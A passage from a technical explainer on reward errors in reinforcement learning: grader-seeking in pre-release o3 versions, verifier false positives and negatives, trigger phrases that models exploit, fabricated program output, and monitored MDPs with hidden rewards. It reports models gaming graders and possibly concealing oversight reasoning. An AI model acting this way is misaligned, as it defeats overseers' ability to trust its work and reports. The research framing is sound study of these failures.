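The late version changed its behaviour according to what it believed the grader rewarded, whereas a fixed habit of finishing tasks would have produced similar rates in both columns. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise and gave up the task, even though the documents said that leadership wanted the task done. This is close to Turner's definition of a *reward optimizer*, an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. But the documents may also have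 made honesty more prominent in general, since both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before.

Tests with neutral coding styles, such as single or double quotation marks, avoid that complication. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, as training progressed, o3 more often followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users, leadership or European law. Its choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend toward the grader's preference was strong in some sets and uncertain in others.

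Results for other models varied widely. Among versions trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

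These results are hard to reconcile with Turner's expectation that reward would be at most a secondary motive. They are easier to reconcile with his account of learning, because reward could have strengthened a habit of working out what the grader scores highly. They don't show whether a model values a good grade for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Both motives produce the same behaviour while the model believes it is being graded.

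Højmark and colleagues studied versions of o3 without safety training, so their rates don't describe the released model. In a separate test that tempts a model to falsify records, OpenAI found that the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% late in the training of these versions to 0.7% in the released o3. The rate of written reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The released model may have acquired better motives, or it may have learned not to write such reasoning down. In March 2026, OpenAI was still looking for a way to tell which.

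## Random and systematic errors in the reward

A reward can also be wrong without tampering. Users press the wrong button, sensors give noisy readings, and test programs miss bugs. The harm depends on whether these errors average out and whether the agent can learn to cause them.

### Noise that averages out

Suppose the agent receives the true reward plus random noise that averages zero whatever it does. The noise adds nothing to any policy's expected return, so the best policy remains the best, but the agent needs more trials to find it. If two actions have mean rewards that differ by δ, and the noise has standard deviation σ, telling them apart takes about

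trials of each action = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a gap of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, each action needs about 1,570 trials. Halving the gap raises this to about 6,280, and halving the standard deviation lowers it to about 390.

A constant error in the reward can be harmless. If a sensor always reads 0.2 too high and every attempt has the same number of steps, the error adds the same amount to every policy's total reward, so their ranking doesn't change. But if the agent can prolong an attempt, it collects an extra 0.2 for every step it wastes.

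### Why pass-or-fail errors shrink the signal

Language models that learn mathematics or programming usually get their reward from a *verifier*, a program or model that checks each answer and issues 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Errors in such a reward can't average zero, because a verifier can only score a right answer too low and a wrong answer too high. A *false positive* is a reward for a wrong answer, and a *false negative* is a reward withheld from a right one. If FPR and FNR are the rates of these errors, then

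average reward for a right answer = 1 − FNR

average reward for a wrong answer = FPR

J = difference between the two = 1 − FPR − FNR

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that ignores the answer has a J of 0. If J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than right ones.

GRPO compares each answer's reward with its group's average, so only this difference matters. If a share c of a large group is right, the average reward is FPR + J × c. Subtracting it and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, gives

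average advantage of a right answer = J × (1 − c) / σ

average advantage of a wrong answer = −J × c / σ

Suppose half the answers are right. With a perfect verifier, right answers get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. With a false positive rate (FPR) of 20% and a false negative rate (FNR) of 10%, J = 1 − FPR − FNR = 0.7, and the average advantages shrink to about +0.7 and −0.7. With rates of 60% and 50%, J is −0.1, so right answers average about −0.1 and wrong ones about +0.1, and training makes wrong answers more likely.

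Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for p, the probability that the model answers a given problem wrongly. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer,

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way p moves. It falls towards 0 if J is positive, drifts at random if J is zero, and rises towards 1 if J is negative. The last two factors make learning slow when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong, and the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

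The equation implies that a verifier with a positive J changes the speed of learning but not its end point. At a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps. This assumes no KL penalty. With one, training settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a lower J means a lower final accuracy.

### Testing the formula on code

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated the unit test results as correct and randomly flipped them at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

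| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the equation predicts. Even a slightly negative J destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, because every update pushed the model the same way.

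The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that false positives did more harm than false negatives here. The standard deviation in the formula can explain this. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, J/σ is about 1.56 when all errors are false negatives and 0.68 when all are false positives. When right answers are this rare, a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong ones gives most of its rewards to wrong answers. Rad and colleagues instead connect the result to their prediction for late training, but that prediction is the opposite of the result, since false negatives should slow the model more once it is nearly always right.

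The runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this on school mathematics with two smaller Qwen models, adding computation by generating more answers per problem. The accuracy gap caused by verifier errors persisted even with much more computation. Developers therefore shouldn't count on extra computation to make up for an inaccurate verifier.

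### How often real verifiers are wrong

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, collected error rates from a survey of 58 studies. Three of the verifiers have rates for both kinds of error, from which J follows:

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
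| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The same study scored the checker and the judge on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The reward model's figures are less comparable because they come from a different test with artificially corrupted wrong answers.

An answer checker compares the final answer with a stored key. A wrong answer rarely matches the key, but a right one can be written in a form the checker doesn't recognize. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the key is 1/3. Small differences in settings can greatly change how many right answers a checker accepts. According to Gupta and Joshi, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten but equivalent answers.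 In another audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were right. Checkers also reject right answers more often outside mathematics. Rule-based checkers recognized 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science.

Unit tests tend to err in the opposite direction, by accepting wrong programs. They run a program on a limited set of inputs, so a program that fails only on other inputs still passes. An automated attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, though this figure does not measure how often wrong programs pass. Tests can also be too strict. When language models wrote replacement tests, 61.9% of those tests wrongly rejected the reference solution.

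A model judging whether an answer is right probably relies partly on features that usually accompany good answers, such as orderly reasoning, but wrong answers can have those too. Some judges accept the features alone. In one study, Llama-3-70B approved an average of 80.6% of "answers" that were only a punctuation mark or a stock opening for a chain of reasoning, and GPT-4o approved 14.6%. Both models are now old, but larger judges in the study were not reliably safer.

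These rates also change as the policy improves. In one surveyed study, a judge with no answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Against the strong model, the judge's J is positive only if it rejects fewer than 17% of right answers. The study compared different models rather than stages of one training run, but the same change could occur as a single policy trains.

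### When the error rate is a poor guide

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, so that right answers to those questions scored 0 and wrong ones scored 1. This made J 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. Training failed when rewards were reversed for 50% of questions, which makes J 0. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to 0% with rewards reversed for only 30% of questions, although J was then 0.4 and the formula predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

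Qwen's tolerance of reward errors is weak evidence that a model can learn new skills from a faulty reward. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for phrases such as "first I need to" without checking its answers, and accuracy still peaked at 70.2%. It later fell because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer. Most of the gain must therefore have come from drawing out skills the model already had, which a poor reward can apparently do. Lv and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, and think Llama tolerated errors poorly because it had fewer such skills.

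Qwen models may also have been trained on the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained that Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved its performance well beyond the starting level, while random or wrong rewards produced either no improvement or small, unstable gains. This matters across the field because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy use a Qwen model.

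In Lv's experiment, the model could not tell which questions had reversed rewards. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied errors that follow a pattern. They call an error *random* if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and *systematic* if it also depends on something else about the question or answer, such as its wording. A policy can learn to cause or avoid an error that depends on how it words its answers.

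They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can always check exactly. They then built one error at a time into the verifier and trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. The table gives the models' true accuracy on new sums after training. Before training, it was about 21% for Qwen and 16% for OLMo.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
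| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so the false-negative rate began near 100%. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words in a way that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. Models can't adapt this way if a verifier rejects every answer on one subject, because no way of answering earns a reward.

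Systematic false positives did much more damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, the models learned to produce them, and by about step 50 the verifier accepted almost every answer. The answers within almost every GRPO group then received equal rewards, so accuracy stalled. Adding "Certainly" to an answer had a similar effect and left the arithmetic mostly intact.

Along with the word "python", the models adopted a new way of answering, in which they wrote a short program and made up its output because they could not run it. For the sum above, one model made up −33.054, while the true answer is 79.637. The verifier rewarded these answers every time, so the models unlearned the step-by-step arithmetic that had worked.

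A verifier that accepts a narrower range of wrong answers can do more harm than one that accepts a wider range. Egashira and colleagues changed the near-miss verifier so that it accepted wrong answers only above the true value, or only below it. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. They suggest that one-sided acceptance pushes a model to guess consistently too high or too low.

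### When a policy finds the trigger

A faulty verifier can't reward a policy for a trigger the policy never produces. Egashira and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. It never wrote the trigger, "python", during training, so the faulty verifier didn't harm it.

If the policy does produce the trigger, the outcome depends on how good the answers containing it are. The *conditional advantage* measures this as the average advantage those answers would have had under a perfect verifier. Suppose one answer in a group of four is right. Under a perfect verifier, its advantage is +1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.58. If the trigger appears in the right answer and one wrong one, the trigger's conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58) / 2 = +0.58.

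They trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a different three-word phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | True accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

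A phrase that tends to appear in correct answers becomes more common as they do, even if it is rare at first. Accuracy rises, then stalls once nearly every answer contains the phrase. The verifier gives a reward of 1 for either correct reasoning or the phrase, so a phrase that tends to appear in wrong answers can displace correct reasoning if it is common enough at the start. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over, while the rarer "let me verify" disappeared. This would fit a result in Rad and colleagues' model, in which the most common of several ways of earning the same reward at the start takes over.

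The trigger also has to work reliably for models to exploit it. When "python" earned a wrong answer the reward only half the time, the models did not exploit it. A wrong answer with the trigger then earned 0.5 on average, while a right answer always earned 1. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, the gap was smaller and training was much slower. Qwen began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps.

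The researchers chose these triggers by hand, but policies have found other triggers in real judges. In one case that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a policy's outputs became "Thought Process:", a phrase its judge accepted as a correct answer. In another, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Flaws in unit tests can be less dangerous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on ordinary programming tests, some of which accept wrong programs, with training on hardened versions. After 400 steps, training on the hardened tests gave a score only 0.20 percentage points higher on new problems, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Each flaw was specific to one task, so a trick that exploits it probably earns no reward on other tasks. The experiment included models with only about a billion parameters, so it doesn't rule out that a stronger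 policy would find a trick that works across tasks.

Similarly, a wrong answer key affects training only if the policy can produce the answer it contains, as *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out. If the key is 42 and the correct answer is 24, a model that never answers 42 gets no reward for that question and learns nothing from it. A model that often answers 42 learns to do so more often. Gupta and Joshi tested wrong keys taken from a model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

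### Correcting the reward

If a developer knows both error rates, simple algebra removes the bias:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

With both rates at 40%, J is 0.2, so a pass becomes 3 and a fail becomes −2. A right answer then averages 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0, which are the correct values. But the correction magnifies the signal and the noise equally, so by the earlier formula, telling a right answer from a wrong one takes about 94 trials of each, the same as with the uncorrected rewards.

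GRPO would also cancel this correction, since it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Developers have to apply the correction after that step, where it amounts to a larger update. Egashira and colleagues describe one such correction as effectively a change in learning rate. It can still help if training would otherwise end too early. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that its version exactly recovers the noise-free update for Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and approximately recovers it for GRPO. Gupta and Joshi report that this version raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points with real reward models, whose error rates the researchers had estimated from labelled examples.

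Some methods need less information. *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (2020) subtracts from each reward another reward drawn at random from elsewhere in the data. This cancels the FPR term and leaves, on average, J times the result that true rewards would have given, so J must be positive but its value doesn't need to be known. A correction by Cai and colleagues needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimate during training by using a small language model to recheck some of the rule checker's rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that this correction raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected right answers in certain formats. With ordinary checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. When the answer keys contained errors that matched the model's own mistakes, the correction failed even with the true error rates.

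*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) presents a method that does not use error rates. It suits verifiers whose rejections are reliable but whose passes are not. A failed unit test, for example, usually shows that a program is wrong, but a program can pass the test and still be wrong. The method therefore trains the policy only on rejections. Its weakness is that a rejection identifies what to avoid without showing what the policy should do instead.

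None of these corrections solves the "python" problem. A formula based on average error rates treats all passes alike, and a policy that has found a trigger changes the rates as it trains. The remedies that researchers have tried on systematic errors mostly repair or replace the verifier:

| Remedy | Cost | Error in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model rechecks a rule checker's rejections | 6% more time per training step | Right answers rejected by ordinary rules | 2.6 to 2.8 points more accuracy |
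| Train the judge to reject known trigger tokens | A search for the tokens | Tokens that a judge wrongly accepts | Prevented all eight collapses, but a new search found tokens that still worked 9% to 31% of the time |
| Audit 16 answers per task and repair the 18 worst sets of tests | The audit and the repairs | Unit tests that pass wrong programs | Removed about half of the false positives |
| Use an exact verifier at every tenth step | An exact verifier for 10% of training | Near misses and "Certainly" | Mostly turned the stall into a delay |
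| Use an exact verifier at every second step | An exact verifier for half of training | "python" | Prevented the collapse |

The first three rows come from the survey by Gupta and Joshi and the last two from Egashira and colleagues. In most of the runs that used an exact verifier, the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both verifiers. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to work against random errors, systematic errors and exploitable false positives together. Only seven studies had tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training.

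A remedy that corrects more reward errors doesn't necessarily help more. *TRUER* (2026) uses a second model to correct rewards that come from a majority vote among the policy's own answers. In one experiment, it raised the share of correct rewards from 95.5% to 96.4% and closed 68% of the accuracy gap between training on voted answers and training on true answers. In another, with a different model and harder problems, it raised the share from 74.8% to 89.2% but closed 39% of the gap.

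Ideally, a developer would predict the failure before paying for a full training run. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, took tasks with an exact verifier, weakened the verifier in seven ways and trained a policy against each version. They could predict the type of failure by auditing the weakened verifier and measuring how often its reward reached the maximum in a short trial run. But their audit compared the weakened verifier with the exact one, and most real tasks don't have an exact verifier.

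Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that developers generally cannot use what they normally observe in this kind of training, including the reward, to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts, or to guarantee fewer of them without also losing right answers. The house robot's shower sensor posed the same difficulty. Moya and colleagues therefore add audits, which provide separate evidence of whether an answer is correct. Their correction uses the audits to make accepted errors less likely and right answers more likely, if it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reinforcement of the errors. In tests on simple bandits and one language model, the correction worked even when they audited only some of the answers.

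## Rewards that are visible only sometimes or at a price

When developers audit only some answers, training proceeds without the true reward for the rest. Robots often lack the true reward too, because it comes from people and sensors that aren't always there. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot whose owner approves of clean dishes and objects to spilled water. If the robot spills water in a room without sensors while the owner is out, the result is still bad, but the robot gets no feedback, and the floor may be dry before anyone returns.

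### An environment and a monitor

A *Markov decision process* is the usual model of states, actions and rewards. Parisi and colleagues add a second process, the *monitor*, which has its own states, actions and rewards and determines what the agent observes of the environment's rewards. For the household robot, the monitor's state might be whether the owner is at home, and one of its actions might be to call the owner over. The monitor's reward is typically negative, such as −0.2 for each call, though it can be positive.

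At each step, the agent sees both states and chooses an action for each process. The environment then generates a reward r and the monitor generates a reward m. The agent sees m, along with either a number for r or nothing at all. Its goal is to maximize the expected value of

(r₀ + m₀) + γ(r₁ + m₁) + γ²(r₂ + m₂) + …

This sum includes every r that the monitor did not show. Hiding rewards therefore does not change which policy is best, but it can make that policy hard or impossible to find.

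An agent learns the wrong behavior if it treats an unseen reward as zero. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for washing a plate and −10 for breaking one, and loses 0.2 each time it calls its owner to find out the reward. If it records 0 whenever it doesn't see the reward, it values washing a plate at 0.8 with a call and 0 without one, so it keeps calling long after it has learned to wash plates. It values breaking a plate at −10.2 with a call and 0 without one, so it has no reason to be careful when it doesn't call.

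Unseen rewards also differ from sparse ones. A robot that receives 0 at every step until it has packed a shoe sees its reward each time, and each 0 is correct. Researchers often help agents with sparse rewards explore by giving them bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states. These bonuses can also help an agent explore when some of its rewards are hidden, but it can't learn from them what the hidden rewards were.

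The household robot can estimate the rewards it doesn't see with a reward model trained on the ones it has seen. This works because the environment's reward depends on what the robot did, whether or not anyone was watching. If the owner objected to a spill on Monday, the same spill is just as bad on Tuesday, when the owner is out. Keeping the monitor separate from the environment also lets the robot plan when to experiment. It can try a new way of stacking plates while the owner is there to judge the result, and use familiar ways at other times.

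### Why an optimistic agent never presses the button

A reward model needs some visible rewards to learn from, so the agent first has to find them. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a small corridor to show why a standard exploration method fails at this.

The method is called *optimism*. The agent starts with a high reward estimate for everything it hasn't tried and always follows the plan with the highest estimate. If the plan earns less than estimated, the agent lowers the estimate and tries something else.

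The corridor has a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right end, and the agent starts next to the small one. A button makes the coins' rewards visible, but pressing it costs something. Suppose that the small coin is worth 0.1 and the large one 1, that the large coin is six steps away, and that the button costs 0.2. Taking a coin ends the attempt, and the discount factor is 0.99. The agent begins by assuming that each coin is worth 2:

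| Plan | Return the agent expects | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Take the near coin | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| Take the far coin | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| Press the button, take the near coin | 1.80 | −0.10 |
| Press the button, take the far coin | 1.70 | 0.75 |

If the coins' rewards were always visible, optimism would work well. The agent would take the near coin, see 0.1, lower its estimate and try the far coin next. With the rewards hidden, it takes the near coin and sees nothing, so its estimate stays at 2 and the same plan looks best again. It never presses the button, because it already assumes the most favourable value for both coins, so pressing appears only to subtract 0.2. It collects 0.1 on every attempt and never learns that it could have had 0.95.

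More frequent feedback doesn't solve this. Suppose every empty cell has a visible penalty that grows with the distance to the large coin. The near coin then looks even better, because taking it ends the penalties soonest. Thompson sampling fails in the same way. An agent that knew the coins' values would have no reason to press the button, whatever those values were, so none of the method's random draws leads the agent to press it.

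### Exploring by counting visits

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling repair this by separating exploration from the estimates of reward. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, where the state includes that of the monitor. At time t, it finds the combination it has tried least, N times so far, and calculates

ln t / N

If this ratio is above a set threshold, the agent heads for that combination. Otherwise it acts on its current estimates. With a threshold of 1, an agent at step 1,000 explores until it has tried every combination at least seven times, because ln 1,000 is 6.9. At step one million, the minimum is 14 tries. The minimum only doubles when the number of steps grows a thousandfold, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time but never stops.

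To reach its target, the agent uses a separate set of estimates for each combination, learned by Q-learning with an artificial reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. The agent can always tell whether it has arrived, so the monitor can't interfere with this learning. In the corridor, "take the far coin with the button on" is one of the combinations, so the agent eventually tries it and sees that the coin is worth 1. It can then collect that coin without the penalty for observing its reward.

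This agent provably learns the best policy under three main assumptions. The monitor must be truthful, meaning it shows either the correct reward or nothing. Every reward must be visible in at least some state of the monitor. The agent must be able to get from any situation to any other, which rules out irreversible accidents. The guarantee doesn't cover supervisors who sometimes approve bad work or verifiers that accept wrong answers, because both break the first assumption.

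The researchers tested the method in small grid worlds with five kinds of monitor. The easiest hid half of the non-zero rewards at random, and the hardest showed rewards only after a correct sequence of penalized actions. They compared six ways of exploring, with 100 runs each. Only visit counting found the best policy in the vast majority of runs with every monitor. Optimism did best when all rewards were visible and moves had predictable results, but hiding rewards at random was enough to make it converge on worse policies.

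The method scales poorly to larger worlds. A grid of 100 cells with five moves, a monitor that is on or off, and a choice of whether to press its button has 2,000 combinations. The agent keeps four million estimates, one for every pair of combinations. It also explores all combinations equally, including those that clearly don't matter.

### Rewards that nobody can ever see

The assumption that every reward is visible somewhere often fails, for instance when a building has no sensors in one wing. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with three choices. One leads to gold bars, one to a snake, and the third to either a treasure chest or a snake, but the agent will never see which. More data can't help it find out, because it would observe the same things in either case.

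They therefore aim instead for the policy that is best if every permanently invisible reward has its lowest possible value, which they call *minimax-optimal*. In their main test environment, the gold is worth 0.1, the treasure 1 and the snake −10. An agent that takes the gold instead of the unknown option ends up 0.9 worse off if that option was the treasure and 10.1 better off if it was the snake.

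The agent can't tell at first whether a reward is permanently invisible or merely hard to see. If it assumes the worst too soon, it never looks, and if it stays hopeful, it looks forever. The algorithm handles this by alternating between two kinds of episode. In "optimize" episodes, the agent assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen. In "observe" episodes, which become rarer over time, it goes looking for those rewards. It favours actions that might still reveal something, and after n failed attempts it takes the chance of success to be at most

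1 − e^(−b/n)

With b = 3, this limit is the highest chance of success at which n failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. It is 63% after three failures, about 10% after 30 and 1% after 300, so the agent gradually gives up on a reward that never appears.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove a limit on how many steps the agent can spend on policies noticeably worse than the minimax-optimal one. The limit is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward, so it is 20 times as high for a monitor that works 5% of the time as for one that always works. They also show, in a simpler bandit problem, that this dependence is essentially the best any algorithm can achieve.

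On 48 benchmarks from the earlier study, the new algorithm beat visit counting in 43 and matched it in the other five. In the environment with the gold and the treasure, some cells had permanently invisible rewards of −10. The new algorithm learned to avoid them and reach the treasure, even with a button that revealed rewards only 5% of the time. The visit-counting agent kept walking into those cells because its reward model started with random guesses about them that were never corrected. When given a description of the unreliable monitor in advance, the new algorithm needed 30% fewer steps on average.

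That environment suits a pessimistic agent, because the invisible rewards really were the worst possible. In a building where most of the unmonitored rooms are harmless, the same agent would avoid all of them for no benefit. The visit-counting agent's failure is also easy to prevent. Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would eventually learn the minimax-optimal policy too if its reward model started with pessimistic guesses.

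### Guessing unseen rewards from similar ones

The algorithms described so far keep a table with a separate entry for each state and action, so they can't apply what they learn in one state to similar ones. A person who had watered plants on one side of a room would water those on the other side too, without waiting for approval. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026; first released in 2025) replaces the tables with neural networks, which can generalize in this way.

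Their simulated robot looks after eight plants in a 10 × 10 room. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for watering the floor. The room has more than 10²¹ possible states, far too many for a table. In the first experiment, the robot could pay 0.2 at any step to see its reward. The researchers compared three ways of handling the steps at which it didn't pay:

| Treatment of unseen rewards | What the robot learned |
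|---|---|
| Fill them in with a reward model | Waters the plants almost optimally and soon stops paying |
| Treat them as 0 | Pays at every step |
| Leave those steps out of training | Pays whenever it waters a plant |

The third robot learned only from the steps where it took a penalty to see the reward, so it never learned that watering is just as good when the reward is hidden.

In the second experiment, the rewards were always visible in the left half of the room and never in the right half. Strictly speaking, no algorithm can solve this task, because everything the robot sees is consistent with watering on the right being harmful. The robot still watered the plants properly on both sides. Mohammedalamen and Bowling measured *overgeneralization* by dividing the reward model's average squared error where rewards are invisible by its error where they are visible. The ratio was 1.004, so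 the model predicted about equally well in both halves.

They then added four cacti to the right half, where watering one earned a reward of −1. The robot's input marked cacti differently from ordinary plants, but the robot watered both about equally often. The ratio rose to more than two billion, mostly because predictions on the left were nearly perfect. If the model predicts +1 for watering a cactus and the true reward is −1, the squared error is only 4. Still, the robot had learned to harm every cactus in the room, and the rewards it could see gave no sign of this.

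One method makes the robot more careful by training 500 reward models from different random starting points, so that their predictions should agree on familiar plants and differ on unfamiliar ones. In each round of training, it draws ten models and improves the policy using either the average of the five most pessimistic or the single most pessimistic one. In this test, the left half of the environment contained plants and cacti, and the right half also contained new kinds of plant. The original robot watered one of the new kinds about four times per episode. Both cautious policies watered it about a fifth as often, and they watered ordinary plants 16% to 30% more than the original robot.

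Unlike the cactus-watering robot, the cautious policies had already seen a kind of plant that shouldn't be watered. If every visible plant benefits from water, all 500 models might predict that a cactus would too, and being pessimistic where their predictions differ would not help. The estimate for the new plant is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 8.0 waterings per episode for the original robot.

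### What a look at the reward is worth

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that can see any reward, but only by incurring a fixed query cost. This is the simplest kind of monitor, in which a single action always reveals the reward. The hard part is deciding when the information is worth the query cost.

Suppose a robot has ten jobs left. Tool A earns a reward of 0.5 per job. Tool B earns the same reward on every job, but that reward is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0, and the robot must query to see which. If it never queries, its best plan is to use A throughout and earn 5. If it instead uses B once and queries the result, the first job earns 0.45 on average. Each of the other nine then earns 0.9 with B if the result was good and 0.5 with A if it wasn't, which averages 0.7. The total is 0.45 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.75 before subtracting any penalty for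 the query, so the robot should accept a penalty of up to 1.75. If only one job remains, the query is worth nothing, because the answer can't change any later choice.

Real rewards are noisy, so an agent seldom learns enough from one query. The value of the first query then depends on what the agent would do after each possible result, including whether it would query again. Krueger and colleagues point out that calculating this value exactly is intractable even for bandits, so they test rules of thumb. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes an agent that treats its current beliefs as part of the state and searches ahead through possible sequences of queries and results. In one of the paper's tasks, the agent should query everywhere, because every reward affects the value of its first choice.

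### When free signals cannot settle the question

Most deployed agents have a free proxy for success and can also run a more expensive check. For example, a programming agent can grade its own patch for free, while a full end-to-end test takes time and money. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) analyses agents that can buy two kinds of evidence: an *audit*, which reveals a hidden fact during the task, and a *verification*, which reveals afterwards whether the task succeeded.

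Wang proves that some problems require verification, however much other data the agent has. Suppose a robot must choose between two doors, one of which is safe. In world A, the left door is safe when two switches match, and the right door is safe when they don't. In world B, it is the other way round. The free proxy rewards the robot for following an arrow painted on the floor, which has nothing to do with safety.

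Even if the robot inspects the switches and follows the arrow a million times, its records will look the same in both worlds, so any rule it learns from them will be the same too. A rule that is always right in world A is always wrong in world B, and choosing at random is right half the time in each. In at least one of the worlds, the robot has a probability of at least one half of falling short of the best policy by 0.5 or more. It needs only one verified attempt to find out which world it is in.

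The argument resembles the one about the house robot whose sensor failed in either the shower or the kitchen, except that here the agent can resolve the uncertainty by verifying an outcome. The argument also doesn't apply if the designers already know how the switches relate to the doors. In Wang's simulations, an agent that could learn the hidden facts but never verified an outcome did no better than chance in any of the seven tasks.

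This problem can also arise with a proxy more useful than the arrow. Suppose the proxy's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 under a trusted policy, and the new policy may differ from that policy by a χ² divergence of at most 1. Wang proves that optimizing the proxy then loses at most 0.2 compared with the best policy allowed. There are also pairs of worlds in which an agent choosing between two policies without verification loses at least 0.035 on average in one of the two worlds, even with unlimited free data.

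### Checking one answer in twenty

If verification is expensive, a developer can check a random sample and combine the results with the free proxy. Wang uses the doubly robust method that Lee and colleagues applied to click logs, with a correction whenever a check takes place:

reward = g + (V/ρ) × (Y − g)

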